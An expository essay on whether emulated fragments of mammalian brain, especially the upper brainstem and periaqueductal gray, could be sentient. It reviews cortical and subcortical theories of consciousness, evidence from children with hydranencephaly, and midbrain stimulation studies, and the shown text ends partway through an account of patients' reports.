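# Brainstem arousal and subcortical emotion systems as welfare risks in brain emulation

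## What an emulated piece of brain contains and where feeling might arise

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model, called an emulation, that reproduces how a particular nervous system works from its measured structure. Researchers record the activity of living neurons, map the connections between neurons in preserved tissue, and use both sets of measurements to set the model's parameters. A simulation, in the broad sense, is any computer model of neural activity, whether or not it copies a particular brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use "simulation" more narrowly, for a model that matches a brain's outputs but need not reproduce the internal processes that cause them.

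Researchers will emulate parts of mammalian brains before they emulate whole ones. As of September 2025, the largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped down to single synapses was a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain's volume, with some 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample was about the same size and also came from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the forebrain. A fragment is an emulated part of a brain that runs without the rest. Which fragments could suffer depends on where in the brain experience arises. Most theorists look for it in the cortex. A minority hold that raw feeling arises much lower, in the upper brainstem, and that the cortex only enriches it. If the minority is right, a small model of the midbrain could suffer while a far larger model of the cortex could not.

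Suffering requires sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. This felt goodness or badness is called valence. A burn has strong negative valence, while seeing a gray wall may have none. Feeling with valence, such as pain, fear, hunger or pleasure, is called affect. In *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020) use "affect" for animals without implying that they consciously feel anything, since researchers can measure the behavior and physiology of fear without settling whether the animal feels it.

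The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) argues in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* that lacking a body does not rule out pain in organoids, pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Phantom pain shows that the brain's pain mechanisms can run without a physical stimulus, and tissue with similar mechanisms might activate them unpredictably. An emulated fragment of brain also has no body, so it cannot flinch or cry out, which are the usual evidence of pain. Any judgment about what it feels has to start from the structures it contains and what those structures do in animals and people.

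### From brainstem to cortex

The brainstem is the stalk that joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain. Its lowest part, the medulla, keeps breathing and heartbeat going. The pons sits above the medulla, and the midbrain sits above the pons. A narrow canal called the cerebral aqueduct runs through the midbrain. The gray matter around this canal, the periaqueductal gray (PAG), takes part in pain, defense, vocalization and bodily regulation. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain's roof, receives signals from the eyes and helps turn the gaze and body toward things.

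The brainstem also contains the ascending arousal system, a set of cell groups whose upward projections keep the forebrain awake. Older texts call it the reticular activating system. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun reported that stimulating small sites in the pons and midbrain activated the entire cortex, and later experiments showed that lesions at these sites left animals drowsy or comatose. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker recounts in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that the result came as a shock because physiologists had widely assumed that the cortex regulated its own sleep and waking.

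The hypothalamus and thalamus lie above the midbrain. The hypothalamus governs hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones. The thalamus passes most sensory information on to the cortex and receives feedback from it. The basal ganglia, deep in the forebrain, help select and start actions. All of these are subcortical. Merker uses "upper brainstem" to mean a system that runs from the roof of the midbrain up into the hypothalamus and the base of the thalamus.

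According to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, the cortex makes up about three quarters of the human brain's mass. It supports language, self-reflection and abstract thought. Its rear areas process vision in detail, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, supports planning and control.

The cerebellum, at the back and base of the brain, holds about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, as Birch (2024) points out in *The Edge of Sentience*. Yet a person born without a cerebellum can have trouble with movement but otherwise normal cognitive development. Neuron counts are thus a poor guide both to where feeling arises and to what an emulation contains. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" once it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. The usual estimate for the human brain is about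 86 billion neurons, nearly 99% of them in the cortex and cerebellum. A model could therefore meet this definition without including the brainstem.

### Enabling experience and constituting it

Both sides accept that a living human needs a working brainstem to be conscious. They disagree about whether the brainstem only enables experience, meaning that it switches experience on, or constitutes it, meaning that brainstem activity is part of the experience itself.

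On the cortex-centered view, experience in mammals requires cortical processing, and the ascending arousal system only enables it. Birch compares this role to that of a power cable, which a computer needs to run a program but which does not run the program itself. On the subcortical view, structures below the cortex can sustain some feeling without it. Birch compares the cortex on this view to a graphics card, which makes the picture vastly richer in a machine that already has its own processor.

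Injuries alone cannot easily show whether the brainstem produces consciousness or only enables other parts of the brain to produce it, because both views predict coma after brainstem damage.

Recordings of brain activity present a related difficulty. Researchers commonly compare brain activity when a person consciously perceives a stimulus with activity when a similar stimulus goes unperceived. Paul and colleagues explain that the difference includes more than the experience. Some of the extra activity comes earlier and makes the experience possible (they call this a prerequisite or enabling condition), and some comes later, when the person prepares a response. The ends of the chain are easy to classify, since nobody thinks the retina is part of the conscious state. Birch sees circular reasoning about the steps in between, because theorists tend to class whatever their rivals think important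 as a mere precursor or consequence.

Whether the brainstem only enables experience or is part of it affects what someone building a fragment would need to include. If it only enables experience, an engineer could give an emulated cortex an arousal drive, an artificial input that replaces the ascending arousal system, and experience might need nothing more from the brainstem. If brainstem activity is part of the experience, a simple wake-up signal would leave out something essential, and an input elaborate enough to supply it would amount to a model of the brainstem.

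### Merker's four arrangements

Merker's first figure shows four ways the cortex and brainstem might together produce the conscious state. All four include enabling activation, or arousal, from the brainstem, but they differ in where the brain does the integration that makes a state conscious.

In the simplest arrangement, connections between cortical areas are sufficient for experience once the brainstem has woken the cortex. If so, an emulated cortex with an arousal drive would have what it needs. In a variant, some signals between cortical areas pass through a relay below the cortex, for instance in the thalamus. Merker still calls this variant cortex-centered because the integration remains cortical, but in that case an emulation without the thalamus would lack connections on which experience depends.

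The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper proposed the centrencephalic hypothesis in the 1950s. It holds that the brainstem supplies an essential component of consciousness by interacting with the cortex. Penfield and Jasper treated epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex under local anesthesia while talking with their patients. Their 1954 book drew on 750 operations, and they reported that the removals never interrupted a patient's consciousness. They also studied absence seizures, in which a person goes blank for a few seconds while both hemispheres discharge in step. Stimulating the cortex never produced the full electrical pattern of such a seizure in their patients, but stimulating the midline of the thalamus did so in cats.

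Penfield and Jasper's operations are good evidence that consciousness does not depend on any one of the cortical areas they removed. They are much weaker evidence that consciousness could survive without any cortex, since every patient kept a good deal of it. Penfield and Jasper did not claim that it could, and they denied that their central system worked independently of the cortex. On their hypothesis, neither an isolated cortex nor an isolated brainstem would be conscious, so the welfare risk would begin when an emulation connected the two.

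In the last of the four arrangements, the brainstem implements a primary form of consciousness by itself. Merker, whose own theory gives the midbrain a central role, applies this arrangement to people and animals that have lost the cortex. It is the only arrangement in which an emulated upper brainstem could feel something without any brain structures above it.

Merker holds that consciousness depends on specific connections between specific kinds of neural function, regardless of size, and that adding tissue will not produce it where those connections are missing.

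### Birch's five positions

Merker's figure concerns brains that have both a cortex and a brainstem. Birch's five positions on what sentience requires cover a wider range of animals and run from least to most inclusive.

- **R1.** Sentience requires mechanisms found only in primates, for instance in the granular prefrontal cortex. Edmund Rolls, who ties consciousness to a sophisticated kind of higher-order thought, belongs here.
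- **R2.** Sentience requires mechanisms distinctive of the mammalian neocortex, the layered sheet that forms most of the cortex. John Eccles gave the special role to large pyramidal neurons in its fifth layer.
- **R3.** Mammals need the neocortex, but other structures can do analogous work in other animals, such as the pallium in birds. Stanislas Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, on which the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it widely, fits this position.
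- **R4.** Even mammals can have a minimal form of sentience without the neocortex, through integrative subcortical mechanisms that crucially involve the midbrain. Animals without backbones have none.
- **R5.** The midbrain claim of R4 holds, and analogous mechanisms can also suffice in other animals. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein defend this for the central complex of the insect brain.

Nobody sits squarely at R4. Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms all hold midbrain-centered theories that are neutral between R4 and R5.

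Birch wrote these positions with living nervous systems in mind. They imply the following for emulated fragments, if we assume for now that a simulation can feel.

| Position | Isolated cortex with an arousal drive | Isolated midbrain |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Could feel only if it includes the primate mechanisms | No feeling |
| R2 | Could feel if the model keeps what is special about mammalian cortex | No feeling |
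| R3 | Could feel if it performs the right function, such as global broadcast | No feeling |
| R4 | No positive reason to expect feeling | Could have minimal feeling |
| R5 | No positive reason to expect feeling | Could have minimal feeling, as could a model of an insect's central complex |

The entries for cortex under R4 and R5 are deliberately weak because, even if the midbrain is enough for sentience, the cortex alone might sometimes be enough too. A theorist who thinks midbrain activity is part of every experience would rule that out. The midbrain entries also need qualifying, because the integrative mechanisms in R4 and R5 involve the midbrain but may not be confined to it. A model cut off at the midbrain's upper edge would lack the hypothalamus, which Merker's system includes.

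Birch notes that in debates about fish or insects, theorists who stress the midbrain worry about sentience while those who stress the cortex play it down. With isolated cortical tissue, the cortex-centered theorists have more reason to worry. The centrencephalic hypothesis is not listed as a separate position. The closest one listed is Antonio Damasio's, which Birch places between R3 and R4 because Damasio stresses both the midbrain and parts of the cortex.

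Birch argues that each of the five has enough evidence behind it to count in practical decisions, so he does not ask anyone to choose among them. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) proposes replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of that standard but merits further study.

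The philosopher Farhan Lakhany objects that Birch's framework is meant to be neutral, but its demand for scientific evidence is a theoretical commitment that excludes biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious. The objection is strong for plants and single cells but matters less for brain fragments, because the range of views Birch accepts includes some that tie consciousness to the cortex and others that tie it to the midbrain.

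### Whether a simulation can feel at all

Running a model of the midbrain poses a welfare risk only if a computer simulation can be conscious, and studying brain anatomy cannot tell us whether one can.

David Chalmers argues that experience probably depends on how the brain is organized, whatever it is made of. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. The person goes on talking and acting as before. If experience faded along the way, the person would be badly wrong about their own mind while their brain worked as well as ever, and Chalmers finds that implausible. As Birch notes, a critic can reply that the replacement might damage introspection, in which case the person's reports would prove little.

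The main reason for doubt is that "the same job" can be defined at different scales. Brains have functional organization at every scale from the wiring between large regions down to processes inside single cells, and Birch argues that any physically possible change of material alters many of the small-scale functions. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, the axon of one neuron combines information about head position and smell strength, and the worm uses the result to steer. A model that treats each neuron as a point leaves this process out. If feeling depends on processes at that scale, a model could reproduce the wiring perfectly and still feel nothing.

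Birch leaves the matter open and argues for caution. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he calls the emulation of an animal nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI. In his book, he proposes treating a complete emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it reproduces the behavior that made the animal one. That test is hard to apply to a fragment, which may have no behavior to reproduce.

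The worry about scale also applies to the midbrain. The ascending arousal system acts largely through neuromodulators such as noradrenaline and serotonin, which change how whole populations of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current brain models still mostly omit neuromodulation.

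## Children born without most of the cerebral cortex

Nobody can yet test an emulated midbrain for signs of feeling. The closest natural comparison is a child with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing at birth but the brainstem still works. It occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 births (Tovar and Thoeny 2020, *Unveiling what is absent within*). If these children feel pain or pleasure, and no leftover cortex explains it, then the subcortical view is right about at least some humans.

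### How the condition arises and what it spares

In hydranencephaly, the cerebral hemispheres start to form and then die. The body absorbs the dead tissue, and cerebrospinal fluid fills the space left inside the skull. The most widely accepted cause is a blockage of both internal carotid arteries, the main blood supply to the front and sides of the brain. *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy* describes experiments in which Myers tied off the carotid arteries and jugular veins of fetal monkeys, returned the fetuses to the womb and examined their brains after birth. The monkeys had hydranencephaly, and it was more severe the earlier he had tied the vessels. Toxic substances and infections such as toxoplasmosis can also cause the condition.

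The brainstem, cerebellum, thalamus and basal ganglia usually remain. Patches of cortex often remain too, because arteries at the back of the brain feed them. Merker lists the lower inner part of the occipital lobe (which processes vision), the underside of the temporal lobe, and strips along the midline that can reach into the frontal lobe. The amount of remaining cortex varies from child to child.

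Children with hydranencephaly may have brainstem damage, although doctors often describe their brainstems as intact. Fisher, Shannon and colleagues (2026), in *Post‐ischemic disruptive sequences*, reviewed autopsies of 46 fetuses whose brains had been deprived of blood or oxygen in the womb. Three had hydranencephaly, and all three also had matching damage on both sides of the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem. Such damage can be hard to see, and in five of the other fetuses the pathologists found it only after staining the tissue for scarring and immune cells. Three cases are very few, and none survived to birth, so children who live for years may have healthier brainstems. Still, if a child seems unresponsive, brainstem damage may be part of the reason, in addition to the missing cortex.

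Anencephaly is a different condition, although older medical writing uses the word for almost any massive loss of the hemispheres. The term now usually means that the top of the neural tube, which develops into the brain, failed to close early in pregnancy. The roof of the skull and most of the forebrain never form, and most affected infants die within hours or days of birth.

Children with hydranencephaly can live much longer, though survival estimates differ widely. Tovar and Thoeny write that most die within weeks or months. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, plotted the survival of 357 people with the condition and found that a small, roughly constant share died in each age bracket. The oldest was still alive at 35. But their sample came from the records of an internet support group. Parents whose baby dies in the first week have less reason to join such a group,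 so the curve probably overstates survival.

### Examinations at home and a week with five families

*Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state*, a 1994 report by a task force of American medical societies, listed severe congenital malformations such as hydranencephaly among the causes of the persistent vegetative state, in which a person wakes and sleeps without showing awareness. Merker objects that the task force gave no evidence that hydranencephaly causes this state and seems to have inferred it from the missing cortex.

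The neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues challenged the classification in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999). They examined four children in their own homes and judged all four to be conscious. Merker explains that the children met the ordinary standard of a neurological examination by responding to their surroundings. The paper's subtitle describes the diagnosis of "developmental vegetative state" as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Aleman and Merker suggest this could happen because these children may need constant affection and stimulation to develop responses at all, and doctors who expect no awareness have little reason to recommend either.

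To add to this small body of evidence, Merker joined the parents' support group in February 2003, read more than 26,000 of its messages and kept about 1,200 that described informative incidents. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families on a trip to Disney World and recorded four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old.

Merker saw children who turned toward sounds and, less readily, toward striking sights. They smiled and laughed when pleased, and they fussed, arched their backs or cried when displeased. A familiar adult could lead a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children preferred a particular toy or tune, and a few kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on favorite toys. Merker thought these few had probably learned the link between the action and its effect.

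Shewmon's examinations and Merker's week of observation in Florida show that some children with this diagnosis do far more than the label "vegetative" implies. They give little indication of how many do, because Shewmon and Merker directly observed at most nine children between them. Merker also arrived with a theory that predicted what he found, and nobody who didn't hold that theory scored his recordings.

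### What 108 caregivers reported

Aleman, who founded the support group, ran an online survey from March 2006 to the end of May 2007. At the time, the group's forums served about 200 families, mostly in the United States. 108 caregivers took part in the survey. Most of its 408 questions dealt with practical matters such as medication and equipment. Aleman and Merker analyzed the 106 questions that might bear on awareness, about half of which had yes-or-no answers. Around 90 people answered a typical question.

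| Question about the child | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96% | 4% |
| Can hear | 93% | 0% (7% did not know) |
| Knows the immediate family | 91% | 9% |
| Smiles | 89% | 11% |
| Recognizes certain voices | 88% | 12% |
| Turns its head to sound | 86% | 14% |
| Can call attention to itself | 67% | 33% |
| Understands what people say to it | 38% | 62% |
| Can see | 31% | 30% (39% said sometimes) |
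| Can make choices | 27% | 73% |
| Reaches for objects | 26% | 74% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt | 9% | 91% |

Of 85 caregivers who explained how their child showed pain, 70 mentioned crying or something like it, and a few mentioned stiffening, grimacing or flinching. For their child's general mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy," 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable."

Aleman and Merker used the percentages to judge whether a trait was typical of the condition, not to measure ability. A gap of at least 75 percentage points between "yes" and "no" answers gave them high confidence that a trait was typical, a gap of 50 to 75 gave fair confidence, and a gap of 25 to 50 gave low confidence. They used the high- and fair-confidence items to describe a typical child, who hears well and sees poorly, tells family from strangers by voice, smiles, cries, and reacts to pain but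 does not act on its source.

Parts of their discussion do not follow this rule. Their portrait of the typical child includes responding to its own name, although only 66% of caregivers reported this, which merits low confidence on their scale. They also treat the answers about three other behaviors as too evenly split to count, but 78% answered "no" on reaching spontaneously, 85% on having a yes-or-no response and 84% on taking turns in play. Each figure is high enough for fair confidence, so by their own standard the typical child does none of these things. The survey therefore gives better evidence of emotional reactions than of deliberate action.

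### Attached observers and disabled bodies

Parents who care for a severely disabled child every day have strong reasons to see a mind in the child. The parents surveyed also volunteered, through a group that one of the survey's two authors had founded and the other had joined.

Aleman and Merker reply that the answers can be used to check for exaggeration. Parents were asked only whether their child had ever rubbed a sore spot, so a parent inclined to exaggerate could easily have said yes, but 91% said no. Similarly, 87% said their child never peered around an obstacle, and 74% said their child gave no hugs or kisses, though most parents would be glad to report them. Caregivers also rated hearing well above sight, which matches medical evidence that few of them are likely to have known.

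This is a good reply to the charge that parents invented behavior, but it helps much less with interpreting that behavior. A mother can accurately report that her child has never rubbed a bruise and still be wrong about why the child cries. In *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, Piccinini published a letter from a grandmother who had helped raise a girl with hydranencephaly. The girl learned to say two words and to color, and her grandmother considered her responses "absolute proof" of voluntary control. One reader replied that voluntary control might occur without felt experience.

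The sample is also a problem because a support group attracts families who keep their children at home and devote a lot of effort to their care, though Aleman and Merker say they have no reason to think it unrepresentative. They mention a woman with hydranencephaly who lived in an institution and whose condition closely resembled the vegetative state. They attribute the difference between her and the surveyed children to care and stimulation. The brainstem damage that Fisher and colleagues found could also explain it, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not include measurements of the children's brains.

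A stranger's examination can underestimate how responsive a child is. When caregivers described how their child told family from strangers, they mentioned withdrawal, avoidance or distress in 60% of the 75 written answers. One child screamed or acted as if asleep when a stranger touched her, so a doctor who met her once in a clinic might record no response.

Disability can also hide capacities. Most of these children have severe movement problems of the cerebral palsy type, and those who cannot reach for things cannot rub a sore knee. This weakens the most awkward finding in the survey, the near absence of responses directed at the painful place. Movement problems may not fully explain that finding, because the question also covered turning toward the part that hurt, and 86% of caregivers said their child turned its head to sounds. But Aleman and Merker point out that poor sight probably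 limits a child's sense of its own body, and a child who has never seen its leg may have no reason to look toward a pain in it.

Crying is the main evidence of pain in these children, but a simple withdrawal system would also be expected to produce it. Tending to an injury would be better evidence, since the brain would have to locate the damage and direct an action at it. Caregivers in the survey almost never see this, but that could be because the children don't feel the pain or because they can't act on it.

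### Remnants of cortex

Few of these children lack cortex entirely, so the remaining tissue might produce any awareness the children have. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* reproduces a brain scan of a congenitally decorticate child and notes that part of the frontal lobe remains.

Merker replies that tissue visible on a scan may not work, since autopsies have found scarring and abnormal structure in such remnants. He adds that the tissue may have lost its connections to the thalamus, and that even healthy patches would lack the network of links between cortical areas that many cortex-centered theories require. But nobody measured the remnants' activity in the children Merker met or in those whose caregivers answered the survey.

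His main argument is a comparison of sight and hearing. In hydranencephaly, visual cortex often survives, but auditory cortex almost never does. If the children perceived through their surviving cortex, they should see fairly well and hear badly. The survey and earlier reports found the opposite. The state of the pathways below the cortex explains this pattern better. The brainstem's hearing system is intact up to a midbrain center that extracts pitch, whereas the optic nerve gets blood from an artery that hydranencephaly usually affects.

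Good hearing without auditory cortex is strong evidence that subcortical structures can distinguish sounds and perhaps familiar voices. Poor sight is much weaker evidence that the remaining visual cortex is not working, because a child with a damaged optic nerve will see badly however well the visual cortex works. The comparison between hearing and sight also does not address emotion, since a spared strip of frontal cortex could contribute to distress or pleasure without helping a child to see or hear.

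To address the possibility that remnant cortex produces such behavior, Merker cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described and filmed in 1926. She smiled in the human way, but microscopic examination after her death found no neural tissue above the thalamus and a thalamus that did not function, so remnant cortex could not have produced her smile. Her case is evidence that the human brainstem can support smiling without the cortex, but it does not show whether she felt anything when she smiled.

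The children are also a poor match for a simulated midbrain. Even if all their remaining cortex is dead, most have a hypothalamus, and usually a thalamus and basal ganglia, and all have a body that sends signals to the brain. Evidence that they feel would be directly relevant to a model of all the structures below the cortex. Gamper's patient comes closer to a model of the midbrain alone, but she is a single case from a century ago.

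### Uncertain diagnoses

Some children diagnosed with hydranencephaly may have much more cortex than the diagnosis implies. McAbee, Chan and Erde (2000), in *Prolonged survival with hydranencephaly*, caution that reported long-term survivors may have had a similar condition instead. Similar conditions include massive hydrocephalus, in which trapped fluid presses the cortex into a thin layer against the skull without destroying it, and holoprosencephaly, in which the forebrain fails to divide into two hemispheres.

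Doctors also mistake hydranencephaly for hydrocephalus. Tovar and Thoeny report that about 1% of infants diagnosed with congenital hydrocephalus actually have hydranencephaly. Atalar (2025), in *Cerebrolith in hydranencephaly*, describes a fetus referred at 26 weeks for hydrocephalus. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) showed hydranencephaly with some occipital tissue left.

McAbee and colleagues' own review of published cases partly answers this objection. It found that some people survived for up to 19 years even without the upper regions of the brain, with a flat electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) and no measurable electrical response to stimulation. Long survival therefore does not by itself show that the diagnosis was wrong. But surviving is much less demanding than recognizing one's mother, and the finding does not show that the responsive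 children in the survey had equally little cortex. Aleman and Merker acknowledge that they knew only the clinical diagnosis, not the details of each child's damage.

### Whether the behavior shows feeling

Even if the caregivers are right about the behavior and no remnant of cortex contributes to it, we still have to infer the children's feelings from their behavior. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who has also spent time with such children, told Scientific American that the evidence for their feelings is "exactly the same evidence" we have for the feelings of a dog or a cat.

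Dogs and cats have a cortex, which weakens the comparison. The philosopher Matthias Michel accepts consciousness in other mammals partly because their brains are organized like ours, and these children lack much of that organization. He argues that much human behavior occurs without awareness, so subcortical activity might produce a child's reactions without any experience. Nigel Pedersen makes a similar point about anencephalic babies in a reply to the philosophy blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* They smile, cry, startle, spit out unpleasant food and become agitated when hungry, yet he considers it clear that they are unconscious.

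Pedersen's example doesn't settle the question for someone who doubts his premise, because a defender of the subcortical view can reply that those babies may feel something too. It does show that smiling and crying are weak evidence of feeling without some independent reason to link them to it. Recognition of familiar people, play that builds up over time and learned use of a switch are harder to dismiss as fixed reactions, though the survey found learned switch use in only 31% of children.

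Merker relies considerably on evidence from absence seizures, the brief lapses that Penfield and Jasper also studied. In the survey, 60% of caregivers said their child had such absences, and most found it easy to tell when the child was "back." Aleman and Merker argue that the child must have come back to consciousness, because the child was never asleep.

That conclusion assumes what it is meant to prove, because a seizure that stops a child from responding would look the same from outside whether or not the child had been feeling anything beforehand. It is also uncertain whether these episodes are absence seizures, since Aleman and Merker note that nobody had studied them physiologically in hydranencephaly. They could be in principle, because an earlier study recorded electrical seizures in a patient with no cortical tissue.

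Doctors have to treat these children without knowing whether they can feel pain. Merker reports that medical staff are often surprised when parents ask for pain relief during invasive procedures. In a commentary published with his article, the pediatrician K. J. S. Anand adds that patients with impaired cortical function receive fewer painkillers than comparable patients without the impairment. Doctors once operated on newborns without adequate anesthesia because they thought newborns could not feel pain.

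### Evidence since 2020 and what a decisive study would measure

No study published since 2020 appears to have tested awareness or pain directly in children with hydranencephaly. Recent papers are mainly case reports, scans and autopsies. Tovar and Thoeny followed one boy through several operations. At five months, an MRI scan showed a brainstem, thalamus and cerebellum but almost no cortex. After an operation at 22 months, he grimaced and cried as the anesthetic wore off, and his doctors took this as a sign that they could remove his breathing tube. He had been receiving opioids at home as palliative care and then needed 24 days in the hospital for withdrawal. The case shows that such a child can become dependent on opioids and agitated during withdrawal, but Tovar and Thoeny did not test whether he felt pain.

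Standard tests of awareness would help more with the remnant-cortex objection than with the question of whether these children feel anything. *Scoping Review on the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment of Pediatric Disorders* describes a test in which a child hears a string of identical sounds with an occasional odd one. In healthy children, the odd sound produces a brain wave called the P300. About half of children in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, also produce it, while children in the vegetative state do not. The wave reflects activity in the cortex, so a P300 in a child with hydranencephaly would show that some of the remaining cortex works. A child with no working cortex would be expected to lack the wave whether or not the child felt anything.

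*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes looking instead for rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the stage most closely linked to vivid dreams. One mother had noticed rapid eye movements in her eight-year-old daughter. Pedersen replies that the eye movements and muscle relaxation of REM sleep could occur without experience, and that these children's EEGs are likely to be highly abnormal.

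A decisive study would need to measure brain and behavior in the same children. Detailed MRI could map the surviving cortex and its connections to the thalamus, and EEG could show whether that tissue responds to sound, touch or light. Separate brainstem tests would show whether an unresponsive child had damage there too. Researchers would then film the children at home, with a caregiver present, while playing familiar and unfamiliar voices in random order. Observers would score the video without sound.

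Learning would be the most informative behavior to test. A child who can work a switch could use it to turn on a parent's voice or stop a mildly unpleasant sound. Researchers could compare this with sessions in which the same sounds start and stop regardless of what the child does. They could study pain during procedures the child needs anyway, always with adequate relief, and check whether better relief reduces both crying at the time and later fear of the same room or equipment.

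If children with no working cortex learned to end what distressed them, and did so flexibly, remnants of cortex could not explain that behavior, and Michel's explanation would be harder to defend. If only the children with active remnants learned, the subcortical view would lose much of its human evidence. Because the children could not describe their experience in either case, Michel looks to people who can speak. He told Scientific American that he would be "blown away" if stimulating structures below the cortex with focused ultrasound restored the sensation of pain to someone who had lost it through cortical damage.

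## Stimulating and destroying the periaqueductal gray

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the midbrain of awake patients, whose descriptions of what they feel are the most direct human evidence that activity in the upper brainstem can set off fear or misery. Researchers have also stimulated the PAG in animals, and have destroyed large parts of it in cats and rats. If the subcortical view is right, stimulation should produce feelings and destruction should blunt them. But the same results would also fit the cortex-centered view if the PAG drives the behavior and the cortex produces the feeling.

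### Columns, inputs and outputs

The PAG forms a tube around the cerebral aqueduct, with a radius of about 4 or 5 millimeters in people. It is very old. *Freud's 1926 conjecture is confirmed* notes that even the lamprey, a jawless fish, has a PAG whose position and connections mostly match those in other vertebrates.

Anatomists divide the tube lengthwise into four columns. The dorsomedial and dorsolateral columns lie above the aqueduct, and researchers often study them together as the dorsal PAG. The lateral column lies beside the aqueduct, and the ventrolateral column lies below the lateral one.

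Stimulating the dorsolateral column of a rodent's periaqueductal gray produces a full defensive reaction. The animal freezes or flees, its eyes bulge, and its heart rate and blood pressure rise, according to *The Dorsolateral Periaqueductal Gray and Its Role in Mediating Fear Learning*. The same column responds to signs of a predator, lack of oxygen and pain from the heart. Stimulating the lateral column tends to produce flight or a threatening posture, with a racing heart. Stimulating the ventrolateral column tends to make the animal go still, often with a slower heartbeat.

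This map is only approximate. Stimulating the dorsal PAG sometimes produces freezing without flight, and the human PAG is too small for many brain-imaging studies to distinguish its columns. *The Brainstem in Emotion* describes one high-resolution study that could distinguish them, in which unpleasant stimuli activated the ventrolateral PAG toward its lower end and the lateral and dorsomedial PAG toward its upper end. The human PAG therefore also seems to have functional subregions.

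*When does consciousness arise?* (Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull, 2026) defends the subcortical view and describes the PAG's connections in detail. The PAG receives signals from the hypothalamus, the prefrontal cortex, the insula (a fold of cortex that monitors the state of the body) and the amygdala (a structure in the temporal lobe that helps detect threats). It also receives signals about injury from the spinal cord. It sends signals down to centers in the medulla that control the heart, blood pressure and pain, and up to the thalamus, which can pass them to the cortex. The PAG can therefore trigger a defensive reaction and send signals about it to the forebrain at the same time, which makes the two views hard to separate here.

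One of the PAG's downward routes suppresses pain by exciting cells in the medulla that reduce the flow of pain signals through the spinal cord. Inhibitory neurons normally suppress this route, and opioids activate it by inhibiting those neurons. In *Surgery in the rat during electrical analgesia induced by focal brain stimulation*, Reynolds (1969) implanted electrodes in the region of the PAG in eight rats. In three of them, continuous stimulation abolished reactions to painful stimuli, though the rats could still move and respond in other ways. He then opened the abdomens of these three rats without chemical anesthetic. *Pain relief by electrical stimulation of the central gray matter in humans* (Hosobuchi, Adams and Linchitz, 1977) reported that similar stimulation relieved pain in patients and that naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, reversed the relief.

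High activity in an emulated PAG could correspond to terror, immobility or relief from pain, depending on which cells were active, so it would not by itself be a sign of suffering. Someone monitoring the emulation would need to know which column was firing and where its signals were going.

### Panksepp's seven systems

Jaak Panksepp argued that mammals inherit seven basic emotion systems, each with its own circuits below the cortex. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. Four have positive valence. SEEKING drives exploration and the pursuit of rewards, LUST governs sexual behavior, CARE governs the nurturing of young, and PLAY governs rough-and-tumble play. The other three have negative valence. RAGE drives attack, FEAR drives freezing and flight, and PANIC/GRIEF produces separation distress.

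Stimulating these circuits produces organized behavior, but such behavior can occur without feeling. Panksepp's main evidence for feeling was that animals care whether the stimulation happens. Rats will repeatedly press a lever to turn on stimulation at some sites and will learn to escape it at others. Experimenters have also used dorsal PAG stimulation instead of electric shock to teach animals to fear something. If the current only moved the muscles into a fearful posture, the animal would have no reason to avoid it.

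He also noted that some people report strong feelings when surgeons stimulate comparable sites. Since the circuits have similar anatomy and chemistry across mammals, he concluded that other mammals feel something similar, and that the feeling arises in the stimulated circuits.

Solms and Panksepp (2012), in *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits*, distinguish having a feeling from knowing that one has it. On their account, an animal could be happy without recognizing that it was. They propose that the upper brainstem and nearby structures support raw, unreflective experience. Higher structures add learning and perception, and the neocortex adds the ability to reflect on experience and describe it.

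This distinction answers the objection that a creature without a cortex could not report its feelings. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since a person's sincere denial of feeling would no longer count decisively against it. Solms and Panksepp openly start from the premise that basic consciousness includes affective states researchers can track through reward and punishment. A critic who rejects that premise can accept all the lever experiments' results and still question whether the rat feels anything.

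### What patients reported

Blaine Nashold and colleagues published an early account of midbrain stimulation in awake patients in 1969. Del-Ben and Graeff (2009), in *Panic Disorder*, summarize it and two other reports. Patients stimulated in the PAG described terror or a sense of impending death and wanted to flee. Their hearts pounded, and they either stopped breathing or breathed too fast. Del-Ben and Graeff note that these reactions closely resemble a panic attack.

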